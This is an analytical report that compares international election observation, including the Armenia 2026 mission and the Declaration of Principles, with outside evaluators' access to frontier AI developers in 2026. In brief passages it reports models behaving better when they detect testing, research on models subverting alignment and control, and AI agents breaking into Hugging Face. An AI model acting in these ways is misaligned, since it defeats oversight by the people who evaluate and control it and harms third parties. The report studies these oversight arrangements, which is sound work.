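# International election observation as a model for guaranteed evaluator access to frontier AI developers

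## Election observation missions and outside evaluators of AI developers

International election observation missions are teams that outside organisations, such as the European Union or the Carter Center, send from abroad to watch a country's election. They gather information, judge the election against stated standards and publish their conclusions, without interfering in the voting or the count. The country holding the election, called the host state, invites the missions and accredits their observers. Accreditation is the official recognition that entitles a named observer to enter and watch.

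Third-party evaluators of AI are organisations outside a developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. Their work is newer than election observation but similar in structure. An evaluator, like an observer, can usually see only what the party under scrutiny agrees to show. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

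The question is which parts of the election arrangement would give AI evaluators access that the developer cannot refuse, narrow or withdraw at will, and which parts depend on the observed party being a state. A company has trade secrets and competitors, so it has reasons to keep outsiders away, but unlike a sovereign state, it is subject to a government that can order it to let them in. People who propose outside evaluation of AI developers mostly cite other precedents, usually bank supervisors or the inspectors who work full time inside nuclear plants. The comparison with election observers is this report's own.

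### The observer organisations and their shared standard

The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) in Warsaw, part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), fields some of the largest missions. It observes elections only in OSCE participating states, which run from North America across Europe to Central Asia. The European Union sends missions to countries outside the Union, each led by a member of the European Parliament. The Organization of American States and the African Union observe elections in their own regions. The Carter Center, a private organisation founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, works on a smaller scale. In *The Structure of International Election Observation Missions*, the ACE Project, an online reference library on elections, puts the Center's minimum core team at four people, compared with ten to fifteen experts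 for ODIHR. But the Center prefers to keep its long-term observers in place for at least three months, longer than a standard ODIHR mission.

All five organisations follow the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation. The Carter Center wrote it with the National Democratic Institute, an American non-profit, the United Nations' electoral assistance division and other partners (Carter Center, 2025), and the sponsors launched it at the UN in October 2005. It had 21 endorsers then and 54 by December 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025). The Declaration defines observation as systematically gathering information about an election, analysing it impartially, and drawing conclusions about the character of the process.

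The Declaration's endorsers are observer organisations, not the states whose elections they watch. It is not a treaty, and ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* (2010) notes that it is not "a formal commitment binding states". The UN General Assembly has expressed appreciation for the Declaration, but this is not binding either.

No host has signed the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*, so it secures access by restricting the observers. Under paragraph 12, as reproduced by the ACE Project, an organisation should not send a mission unless the host guarantees certain conditions, including unimpeded access to every stage of the election and all its technology, accreditation throughout the country, and freedom to publish without interference. Observers may ask the host to put the guarantees in a written memorandum. An endorser that departs from the terms has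 to explain why in public. A host that breaks them faces no penalty under the Declaration except that observers may stay away, or come anyway and report what they could not see.

### One mission in order: Armenia, 2026

On 6 February 2026 Armenia's president called a parliamentary election for 7 June. Three days later two ODIHR election advisers and an officer of the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly began a four-day visit to meet officials, parties, journalists and civil society groups. This needs assessment mission took place before the formal invitation to observe, "in anticipation of" one (ODIHR, 2026). Its purpose was to recommend whether ODIHR should observe the election and, if so, in what form.

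According to the handbook, a full mission suits a country where people have limited confidence in how officials will run the vote. A limited mission leaves out the large election-day contingent. An election assessment mission is smaller still, with about a dozen analysts for two weeks, and draws no overall conclusion. ODIHR uses the smaller formats both where serious trouble at the polling stations is unlikely and where the contest offers so little real choice that watching the polling stations would add nothing, so a mission's size is a poor guide to the quality of the election. In Armenia, everyone the advisers met wanted an extensive presence, mostly because politics there had become polarised. On 19 March ODIHR recommended a full mission with 24 long-term and 250 short-term observers.

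The official invitation followed, and the core team reached Yerevan on 22 April. It had 13 experts from 11 countries, according to ODIHR's *Armenia, Parliamentary Elections, 7 June 2026* (2026). In a core team, one analyst follows the election administration, another the law and court cases, and others the parties and the media. ODIHR can add specialists in fields such as electronic voting or campaign finance. The long-term observers, who eventually numbered 30, arrived a week later and left for the regions on 1 May. Long-term observers work in pairs of different nationalities and normally stay in their region until after the vote. They meet local officials, candidates and civil society groups, and file weekly reports. On 22 May the mission published an *Interim Report* (2026) on its first four weeks.

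The short-term observers arrived on 3 June and travelled to their areas on 5 June, which left them one day there before the polls opened. Their narrower job is to go from one polling station to the next and fill in a standard form at each, and the mission's statistical analyst turns the forms into figures overnight. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that 457 observers from 42 countries, including the delegations of three parliamentary assemblies, were at work on election day. They watched voting at 1,403 of some 2,000 polling stations and assessed it positively in 98 per cent of their observations. They watched the count at only 158 stations and were satisfied at 144 of them. Coverage dropped mainly because a pair of observers can visit several polling stations during the day but can sit through only one count at night.

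Results then went up to 38 territorial commissions, and observers visited all of them. In 11, officials kept observers away from the entry of polling station figures into the computer system. The Central Election Commission had verbally instructed officials to do this, citing cyber security. The observers could only record the restriction. Under ODIHR's code of conduct, they may ask questions and point out irregularities to officials, but they may not give instructions or overrule decisions. Individual observers also may not discuss their findings with journalists, because each has seen only a small part of the election.

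The mission published its preliminary statement on 8 June, the day after the vote. ODIHR and its partners concluded that voters had had "a genuine choice among political alternatives in a well-run process". They also criticised pressure on public employees to attend ruling-party events, public television's bias towards the ruling party, and the restriction on watching data entry. The statement came out before the authorities had dealt with late complaints or announced final results, and the observers said that their final assessment would depend partly on those stages. Most observers left within days, and the core team was due to leave on 17 June.

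The mission ends with a final report that includes recommendations. Under the handbook, the report should appear about two months after the election process ends, but it can take longer. ODIHR's report on Armenia's June 2021 election appeared that October, with 24 recommendations. For the 2026 election, ODIHR promised a report after "some months", while the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, one of its partners on election day, issued a separate final report, as PAN.am (2026) noted in *PACE presents final assessment of Armenia elections*. Final reports also cover how far earlier recommendations have been carried out. After Moldova's 2025 election, ODIHR counted nine as fully implemented, 12 as mostly implemented and 21 as partially addressed.

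### Observing, supervising and certifying

ODIHR had no say over the result at any point in this sequence. Armenia's own election commission was due to certify the official figures on 14 June, according to Armenpress (2026). Certifying an election gives its result official standing, while supervising one means having authority over how it runs, including the power to make officials change what they are doing. Outsiders have occasionally taken on these roles. The UN supervised the election that led to Namibia's independence in 1989, and its envoy certified the result of the 2010 presidential election in Côte d'Ivoire. Observers neither certify nor supervise elections. The news site commonspace.eu, covering the Armenian mission, pointed out that the mission's recommendations have no legal force and that only Armenia's citizens can finally say whether the election was free and fair.

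The Declaration bars missions from certifying voting technology as acceptable, even where they have had full access to it. An organisation should also stay away from a clearly undemocratic election if its presence is likely to look like approval. If it does go, it should state publicly that it does not approve the election. The same confusion can arise in AI evaluation. When a company announces that outsiders tested its new model, customers may well assume that the testers approved it, whatever they concluded.

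### What outside evaluators of AI do

Testing is the most familiar kind of evaluation. The evaluator gets access to a model, gives it tasks and records what it does. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, while others examine how the model behaves. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. This complicates testing, because a model that can detect when it is being tested (an ability called evaluation awareness) may behave better during the test than afterwards.

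An evaluator can also review a company's claim that a model is safe enough to release, checking whether the evidence supports it. This requires internal test results and red-team transcripts, which record people's deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. In an incident investigation, the evaluator studies something that has already gone wrong, such as a model acting outside the limits its operators set. The evaluator has to reconstruct events from logs, incident reports and the accounts of staff who were there.

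These jobs require very different amounts of cooperation. An evaluator can run many tests through the same interface that paying customers use, without seeing the company's internal files. A review of safety claims needs documents that the company would not otherwise share with outsiders. An investigation needs documents and witnesses when the company may be worried about lawsuits, so voluntary access is probably most fragile there.

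A short test of a finished model, in the days or weeks around its release, resembles an election mission with only short-term observers. It can produce good data about what the testers observed, but it gives them little insight into how the model came to be that way or what worried the company's own staff. The Declaration allows such narrow missions only if they state publicly that their conclusions are limited in scope and draw none about the election as a whole. Applied to AI, that rule would prevent an evaluator who had spent two weeks testing a model's hacking skills from declaring the model safe.

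Embedded evaluation is the long-term alternative, in which an evaluator works inside the developer over a period, with access close to that of an employee. The idea gained prominence in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it as a way to verify that AI companies were slowing down. It mainly adds the chance to talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor handed a million documents is no better off than one handed nothing, and that "These auditors need access to people, primarily." ODIHR keeps observers in the regions for weeks for much the same reason. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which is similar to how a core team divides up the work of observing an election.

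The resemblance has limits. ODIHR's observers may not observe in their own country, they work from their own offices or lodgings rather than the election commission's, and they go home soon after the vote. An embedded evaluator would share a building with the staff under examination for as long as the arrangement lasted, and Chiodo expects that friendships with them would make criticism harder. Observers from 54 organisations can also use the Declaration to tell a host what a credible mission requires. Evaluators would have no equivalent, since Krywko found that AI auditors had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, and this leaves the company largely free to write the terms of entry.

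## Invitation: how observers get in and how they are kept out

Foreign observers have no right to enter a polling station unless the host country grants it. National law decides who may be present during the voting and the count, and the host issues the visas. The Declaration of Principles calls elections an expression of sovereignty and tells organisations to wait for an invitation, or some other sign that the host is willing, before they send a mission. Patrick Merloe of the National Democratic Institute, who helped negotiate it, attached the full text to his testimony before a US commission, *Statement of Patrick Merloe* (2006). Under paragraph 12 of the Declaration, the invitation has to arrive early enough for observers to analyse every important stage of the election, and the host has to promise not to limit the mission's size or interfere in the choice of its members. By that standard,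 a serious organisation should turn down an invitation that comes too late or covers too few people.

### The Copenhagen commitment

Most governments can decide at each election whether to let observers in, but the OSCE's participating states have given up some of that freedom, at least on paper. In June 1990 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which later became the OSCE, adopted the Copenhagen Document, a set of commitments on human rights and elections. In paragraph 8 the states declare that observers can improve elections and that they "therefore invite observers from any other CSCE participating States", together with any appropriate private organisation that wishes to come. This is a general invitation, which each government puts into practice by sending a letter before an election. The wording also leaves the government little room to choose which observers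 come.

Two phrases weaken the promise. The invitation applies only "to the extent permitted by law", so a country's own laws can restrict observers' access. In 2012, the attorney general of Texas warned ODIHR that its observers might be prosecuted if they came within 100 feet of a polling place, because state law did not allow them there. For elections below the national level, countries promise only to "endeavour to facilitate" similar access.

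The Copenhagen Document is a political commitment, not a treaty, and ODIHR cannot take a state that ignores it to court. The OSCE also takes its decisions by consensus, so the offending state can usually block a joint response. Other governments can protest and treat the election result with suspicion. In his 2006 testimony, Merloe read paragraphs 6 and 8 as a commitment to accept observation, and complained that some states were attacking ODIHR and refusing accreditation to other respected organisations. The commitment had not stopped those states, but it gave him grounds to criticise them.

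### Late letters, caps and visas

A government can usually keep observers out without openly refusing them. ODIHR received its invitation to observe Russia's December 2007 parliamentary election only about a month ahead, with a limit of 70 observers. The visas then did not arrive, and ODIHR called off the mission in mid-November.

ODIHR recommended sending 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers to Russia's parliamentary election of September 2021. Russia said that it would admit 60 people, 50 from ODIHR and ten from the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly. It cited the pandemic, although ODIHR could find no entry or travel rules that clearly required a cap. Sixty observers could have visited only a tiny share of Russia's more than 90,000 polling stations. ODIHR and the Assembly sent no observers. A cap like this is useful to a host because observers must either accept a mission too small to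 find much or decline and let the host say that it invited them.

Russia did not invite ODIHR to observe its March 2024 presidential election. It did receive observers from friendlier bodies, including the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics, whose mission approved of the vote. A host that can find such a substitute has less to lose by shutting out the stricter organisation.

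Late invitations kept ODIHR away from two elections in 2025. Belarus invited it about ten days before the presidential election of 26 January, whereas the core team in Armenia had more than six weeks. Georgia's government invited ODIHR less than a month before the local elections of 4 October, and ODIHR replied that this left too little time for meaningful observation. Georgia could also point out that only the weaker of the two Copenhagen promises covers local elections.

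An invitation can also be withdrawn. Venezuela, which is outside the OSCE and has made no such promise, invited the European Union to observe its July 2024 presidential election, then revoked the invitation in May. The Carter Center still observed the election and concluded that it could not be considered democratic, but its mission was much smaller than the EU's would have been.

### Why governments that cheat invite observers

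Many governments that plan to cheat let observers in, which is odd because they could so easily keep them out. *Standardizing the principles of international election observation*, a legal study by Misk, reports that major international organisations have observed more than half of the world's elections since the late 1980s, and reviews several explanations for the growth. One is that new democracies wanted help, but the political scientist Judith Kelley has pointed out that transitions to democracy were more common in the 1970s and early 1980s, before observation became widespread. Another is that the practice spread from Latin America, but observers were already working elsewhere by 1980. A change in attitudes to elections and human rights after the Cold War fits the dates better, though Misk finds that explanation incomplete too. It also does not explain why a leader who plans to cheat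 would want observers present.

Susan Hyde, also a political scientist, tries to explain this in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011). Her pseudo-democrats are leaders who want the rewards of looking democratic but will cheat to keep power if they have to. In her account, the practice began with honest governments that outsiders did not yet trust. Anyone can announce that an election will be fair, so these governments invited foreigners to check, which was riskier for a cheat than for them. Western governments and international lenders came to treat the invitation as a sign of good faith, and as the Cold War ended they attached more aid and diplomatic support to it. Once most honest governments were inviting observers, a government that did not seemed to have something to hide. Many cheats then invited observers too, choosing to risk being caught rather than look guilty straight away.

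In Panama in 1989, for example, the military ruler Manuel Noriega let in a delegation led by Jimmy Carter, who publicly accused the government of stealing the election. On Hyde's account, leaders like Noriega only had to expect that refusing observers would hurt them more than inviting them, and no one had to persuade them that observation was right. The theory also explains why long-established democracies could do without observers for decades, since outsiders already believed their results. Hyde's signal is harder to separate from plain pressure, because governments will behave much the same whether a donor demands an invitation or merely distrusts governments that don't issue one.

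The choice facing a cheat can be written as a small sum. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a cheating government gains B if observers come and pass the election, and loses C if they catch it, which happens with probability d. If it refuses to invite them, it loses R in aid and reputation. Inviting is then worth (1 − d)B − dC on average, and refusing is worth −R, so the government invites when

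(1 − d)B + R > dC.

With B = 4 and C = 10, the choice depends on R and d as follows.

| Cost of refusing (R) | Chance of being caught (d) | Average result of inviting | Result of refusing | The cheat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −5 | Invite |
| 5 | 0.6 | −4.4 | −5 | Invite |
| 0 | 0.6 | −4.4 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0 | Invite |

In the first two rows, the cheat expects to lose by inviting observers but would lose more by refusing them, which is the dilemma in Hyde's title. In the last row, the cheat would lose nothing by refusing, but it invites observers anyway because they are very unlikely to catch it and will probably give it a good report.

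Suppose that half of all governments are honest, and that honest governments always invite observers and always pass. If cheats also invite observers, the chance that a host is honest remains 50 per cent after the invitation. A clean report raises it to about 53 per cent if observers catch one cheat in ten, and to 71 per cent if they catch six in ten. In the third row, only honest governments invite observers, so an invitation is enough to show that the host is honest. An invitation is therefore poor evidence of honesty when detection is weak. Making refusal more damaging to governments gets observers into more countries, but it also means that outsiders have to judge a host by what the observers were able to find.

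The calculation overstates how effective observers are because it treats d as fixed. Hosts can lower d by capping the number of observers, inviting them late or cheating in ways they are less likely to notice.

### The pledges of September 2026

Until 2026, frontier AI developers lost little by keeping outsiders away from their internal work. That began to change over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own. In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Politicians in Washington were discussing urgent regulation.

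In a 12 September essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company permanently. They would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The commitment was unilateral and took effect immediately, and Amodei called on every other frontier developer to follow. As a next step, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards, which would be easier if each could believe what outsiders reported about the others.

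This resembles the start of Hyde's story, in which a party that says it is trustworthy offers to let others check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by pledging that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. By the end of the month, leaders of frontier AI companies had called for embedded evaluators as the first step in pacing AI development, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, an evaluator that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, welcomed the commitments but warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

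On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, and a separate internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment of the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

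The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, laws may eventually follow. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

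The Accord is comparable to paragraph 8 of the Copenhagen Document in that no court can enforce either promise. But the Copenhagen promise is more specific about who may come. It covers observers from any other participating state, and ODIHR's job is to act on it, plan a mission and announce publicly when no invitation has arrived. Under the Accord, each company sets up its own four layers, so presumably it also chooses its own evaluator, and no organisation has the job of asking for access. The Accord is also much vaguer than Amodei's pledge. A company could arguably satisfy it by having an auditor spend a fortnight checking the controls and report privately to the board.

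Within 17 days, one company's specific and fairly risky offer had become something all six could sign, but it had lost most of its detail. Signing probably gave the companies more to lose by refusing, since a signatory that admits no evaluator now breaks a public promise, though how much it would lose is unclear. Governments that turned observers away risked losing foreign aid. AI companies would most likely risk losing the confidence of investors and customers, which mattered a good deal in September 2026. Basu notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. These sums also increase B, the reward for a good report, which attracts careless companies as well as careful ones.

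Anthropic began to carry out its pledge about a month later. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents in July.

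### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The assessors would receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). The assessors would also be able to talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

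Apollo Research will study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety.

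Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) he objected that the agreements do not meet Altman's 12 September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the Accord, which he found plausible, but did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating to the Accord's weaker commitment. He hoped that he was wrong and that the pilot would lead to full access. He also thought that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

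The terms support his point about access. An employee's access does not normally depend on an agreed list of research questions, and Apollo Research itself refers to "scoped rules of access" and calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at a group called Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, the chance of detection would be low however skilled the assessors were, and OpenAI's decision to invite them would be weak evidence about its models.

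In the pilot, as in Russia's 2021 offer of 60 places, the host decided how much the visitors could cover. ODIHR sent no observers, while Apollo accepted access after OpenAI agreed that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Both decisions are defensible. ODIHR's absence was easy to understand because it could cite the Declaration. An AI evaluator that withdraws has nothing similar to cite, and a less demanding competitor may take its place. Apollo's team will also see material that no one could study without access. But if evaluators accept every offer, developers have no reason to make better ones.

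### Companies that admit no one, and access that can end

Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest cases of developers that have brought evaluators inside. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the Accord but do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators, though all three have given METR some access. In an exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. xAI has given METR model access for testing.

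The clearest examples of developers that have taken no part are Chinese. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments and labels each one either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The second label applies to three assessments from 2025, which covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. METR could carry them out because these developers let anyone download their models. Election observers whom a government shuts out have no comparable way to watch the voting. But evaluators still need an invitation to learn how a company trained its model, what went wrong along the way and what stronger models the company is using internally, because a downloaded model shows none of this.

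Outside evaluation also needs an invitation that lasts. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, described outside access in the months before the November 2026 midterm elections as "a purely voluntary action undertaken by the developers themselves". He complained that evaluators investigating an incident were given six days and then had to explain publicly how much they were not allowed to do. He thinks evaluators are more likely to go easy on companies that can still choose whether to be evaluated, and he wants the government to secure evaluators' access.

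The autumn pledges have not removed that choice. Anthropic calls its arrangement permanent, but it made the commitment on its own and can withdraw it unless a contract or law prevents it. OpenAI's agreements are signed, and its protocols include a procedure for settling disputes. A signed agreement may allow an evaluator to sue if the company breaks the terms, which ODIHR cannot do under the Copenhagen Document. How much that protects the evaluator depends on the contract's terms for early termination, and OpenAI would not be obliged to sign again.

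A company that ordered evaluators out halfway through an investigation would attract roughly as much suspicion as Venezuela did when it cancelled the European mission. Letting a four-month pilot expire would attract much less. An election has a fixed date, so everyone knows when observers should be present, but nobody outside an AI company knows when its next dangerous training run will start, and it may well start after the evaluators' access has ended.

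## Accreditation, funding and independence

After a country invites observers, its authorities accredit the individuals who may enter polling stations. Under paragraph 12 of the Declaration, as reproduced by the ACE Project, the authorities should promise to accredit everyone an observer organisation selects, provided that the organisation meets "clearly defined, reasonable and non-discriminatory requirements". A host can ask to see passports, for example, but should not reject an observer because it disliked her last report.

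Accreditation shows only that the host has admitted an observer. An election commission has little reason to check whether observers are competent or honest, and it gives the same accreditation to a mission that will criticise the election as to one that has come to praise it. The Declaration leaves quality control to the observer organisations, which accept a set of duties when they endorse it.

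Under paragraph 6 of the Declaration, nobody with a political, economic or other conflict of interest that would interfere with impartial work may join a mission. A mission should not take money or "infrastructural support" from the government it is observing, which presumably rules out free offices and cars. It should be ready to name its funders on reasonable request. Every observer has to read a code of conduct and promise to follow it. No outside body polices these duties. Any international organisation can endorse the Declaration. Other endorsers may question an organisation that breaks its terms, but nobody can expel it.

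The funding rule still allows hosts to pay indirectly. The OSCE's participating states, including the countries ODIHR observes, provide most of its funding, and governments second most of its short-term observers. Pooling the contributions protects ODIHR's independence, because a host such as Armenia pays a small share of a common budget and does not pay for the mission that observes its elections.

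### Observers who always approve

Ten observer organisations, some of them domestic, watched Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. The OSCE's mission concluded in a 42-page final report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, in a ten-page report, found the election "competitive, open, free". A smaller regional body, the Organization for Democracy and Economic Development, said the vote had met the OSCE's standards.

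Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) use this story in *Zombies Ahead* to introduce low-quality monitors, also known as zombie or shadow observers, which are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Some send a handful of people for election day only, and some praise the vote before the polls have closed. The study covers 141 observer organisations across 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies. Low-quality monitors attended about 23 per cent of the elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality observers stayed fairly level, and by the end of the period the two kinds were present about equally often.

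These figures depend on a rough test. Bush and her colleagues first counted an organisation as low-quality if it had not endorsed the Declaration. Of the 141 organisations, 107 had not. Because signing takes little effort and an honest group might never have heard of the Declaration, they also tried a second test, which counts an organisation as low-quality if it mostly publishes no final report or one of under three pages. (Reports from high-quality observers average 43 pages.) On this test 113 organisations fail, made up of 99 of the 107 non-endorsers and 14 of the 34 endorsers. Failure to endorse the Declaration is therefore a strong warning about an organisation, but endorsement is only mildly reassuring.

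The data only weakly support the obvious explanation for the growth, that governments that cheat invite friendly observers to cover for them. A country's level of democracy was a poor predictor once the researchers allowed for other factors, and ties to Russia were a better one. An otherwise average country had an estimated 42 per cent chance of hosting a low-quality monitor if it exported nothing to Russia, and a 60 per cent chance if it sent a quarter of its exports there. This is a correlation, but it fits the history. In the early 2000s, protests brought down several post-Soviet governments after elections that ODIHR had criticised, and Russia began to promote alternatives. One of them, CIS-EMO, is formally a non-governmental organisation, but Susan Hyde found its reports "virtually identical" to those of the Commonwealth of Independent States, so its legal form is little evidence of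 independence.

Governments can use shadow observers to escape the dilemma that Hyde described. They appear to follow the norm of inviting observers while changing who judges the election and by what standard. The political scientists Debre and Morgenbesser call this tactic "mock compliance" in *Out of the Shadows* (2017), which studies Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt. After Zimbabwe's 2013 election, which Western groups criticised and the Southern African Development Community endorsed, President Robert Mugabe said that "we abide by the judgment of Africa".

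### Shopping for a verdict

A friendly mission could help Mugabe without convincing everyone. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when observers disagree, using press reports of verdicts by 43 organisations in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. When at least one mission criticised an election between 1990 and 2012, another contradicted it 46 per cent of the time. From 2000 onwards, the figure was 55 per cent. Judith Kelley had earlier found a slightly lower rate in a smaller sample ending in 2004, and had warned that governments expecting criticism might "forum shop" among organisations with different biases and methods.

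Disagreement among observers seems to protect the government. Morrison and her colleagues' model predicts about 12 protests, clashes or similar events after unanimous criticism, but fewer than two after a split verdict. Governments that invite friendly observers may also be better at preventing protest in other ways, so the team ran a survey experiment in Turkey that randomly varied what people read. Those who read competing verdicts thought better of the election, and were less inclined to support protest, than those who read only criticism. Survey answers don't show whether people would join a demonstration, but the experiment makes it more likely that the disagreement itself has an effect.

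Most voters cannot tell a good mission from a bad one. Few know the organisations by name, and some distrust the better-known ones. Bush and Prather found in an earlier study that Arab League observers in Tunisia did more for an election's credibility than observers from the EU or the United States, even though the EU and US observers had stronger records.

A host can also find leniency among reputable observers. An analysis of more than 600 elections in 138 countries, described in The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (2018), found that Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. Kelley's *Election Observers and Their Biases* also found systematic leanings among international monitors. Daxecker and Schneider's *Who Invites Whom* argues that governments deliberately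 invite a mix of strict and lenient missions to improve their chances of a favourable assessment. Azerbaijan had more than 20 observer groups at its 2013 election.

Shopping for a favourable observer can work even if every observer is honest, because honest observers miss things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any competent evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of missing a fault in an AI model. A company that hires one evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of a clean report. If it hires five who work independently and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance rises to 83 per cent, since all five will catch the fault only 17 per cent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). Election observation missions publish their own verdicts, so a host can surround a bad report with good ones but cannot hide it. An AI company might be able to hide a bad report if its evaluators work under confidential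 contracts.

### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI evaluators' nearest equivalent to the Declaration's independence rules is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It published this open letter on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, and more than 100 people signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

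1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No frontier developer should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. They should disclose and reduce any remaining conflicts of interest.
2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
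3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, with only limited redaction, and should be able to go directly to the company's board.
4. The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. This covers lawsuits, and it also requires funding that will continue after a critical report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data.

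The funding rule for evaluators is looser than the one for election observers. An observation mission should take nothing from its host, but a developer could pay an evaluator a fixed fee and still satisfy the first condition. The fee wouldn't depend on the evaluation's findings, but the next contract might. The fourth condition addresses this by requiring secure funding, though it doesn't specify the source.

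The election research shows a risk in the second condition. Several evaluators are less likely than one to miss a fault, but if they disagree in public, the company can quote the one it prefers. Asking them to explain their disagreements is a sensible safeguard, but it helps only if they have examined the same thing. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have separate subjects, so they are unlikely to contradict each other or catch each other's mistakes. The company then exerts its influence by deciding who examines what.

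The signatories also cite AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms of access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations. The early adopters they list are all evaluators: METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report*; Transluce, for an evaluation concerning mental health; and SecureBio. These terms help outsiders see how free an evaluator was, but they do not establish that its tests were any good. They therefore leave the gap that Krywko found, the lack of an agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

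The letter does not give an evaluator that withdraws a shared rule to cite, as the Declaration does for ODIHR. Its signatories signed as individuals, and it is addressed to companies. It does not commit METR or Apollo Research to decline to work with a developer that refuses the conditions.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all the evaluators that now work inside them. The choices look respectable, but evaluators know that a developer can choose differently next year.

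Evaluators' financial ties to AI developers vary. METR says it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Accenture, a large consulting firm and one of Anthropic's evaluators, set up a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to bring its models to corporate customers. Regardless of the quality of Accenture's work, this seems to conflict with the Forum's rule against evaluators having other significant business with the developers they evaluate.

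Critics such as Joe Bak-Coleman don't think refusing company money is enough to establish independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published on 28 November 2026, he looks at the people and donors behind the Forum's members.

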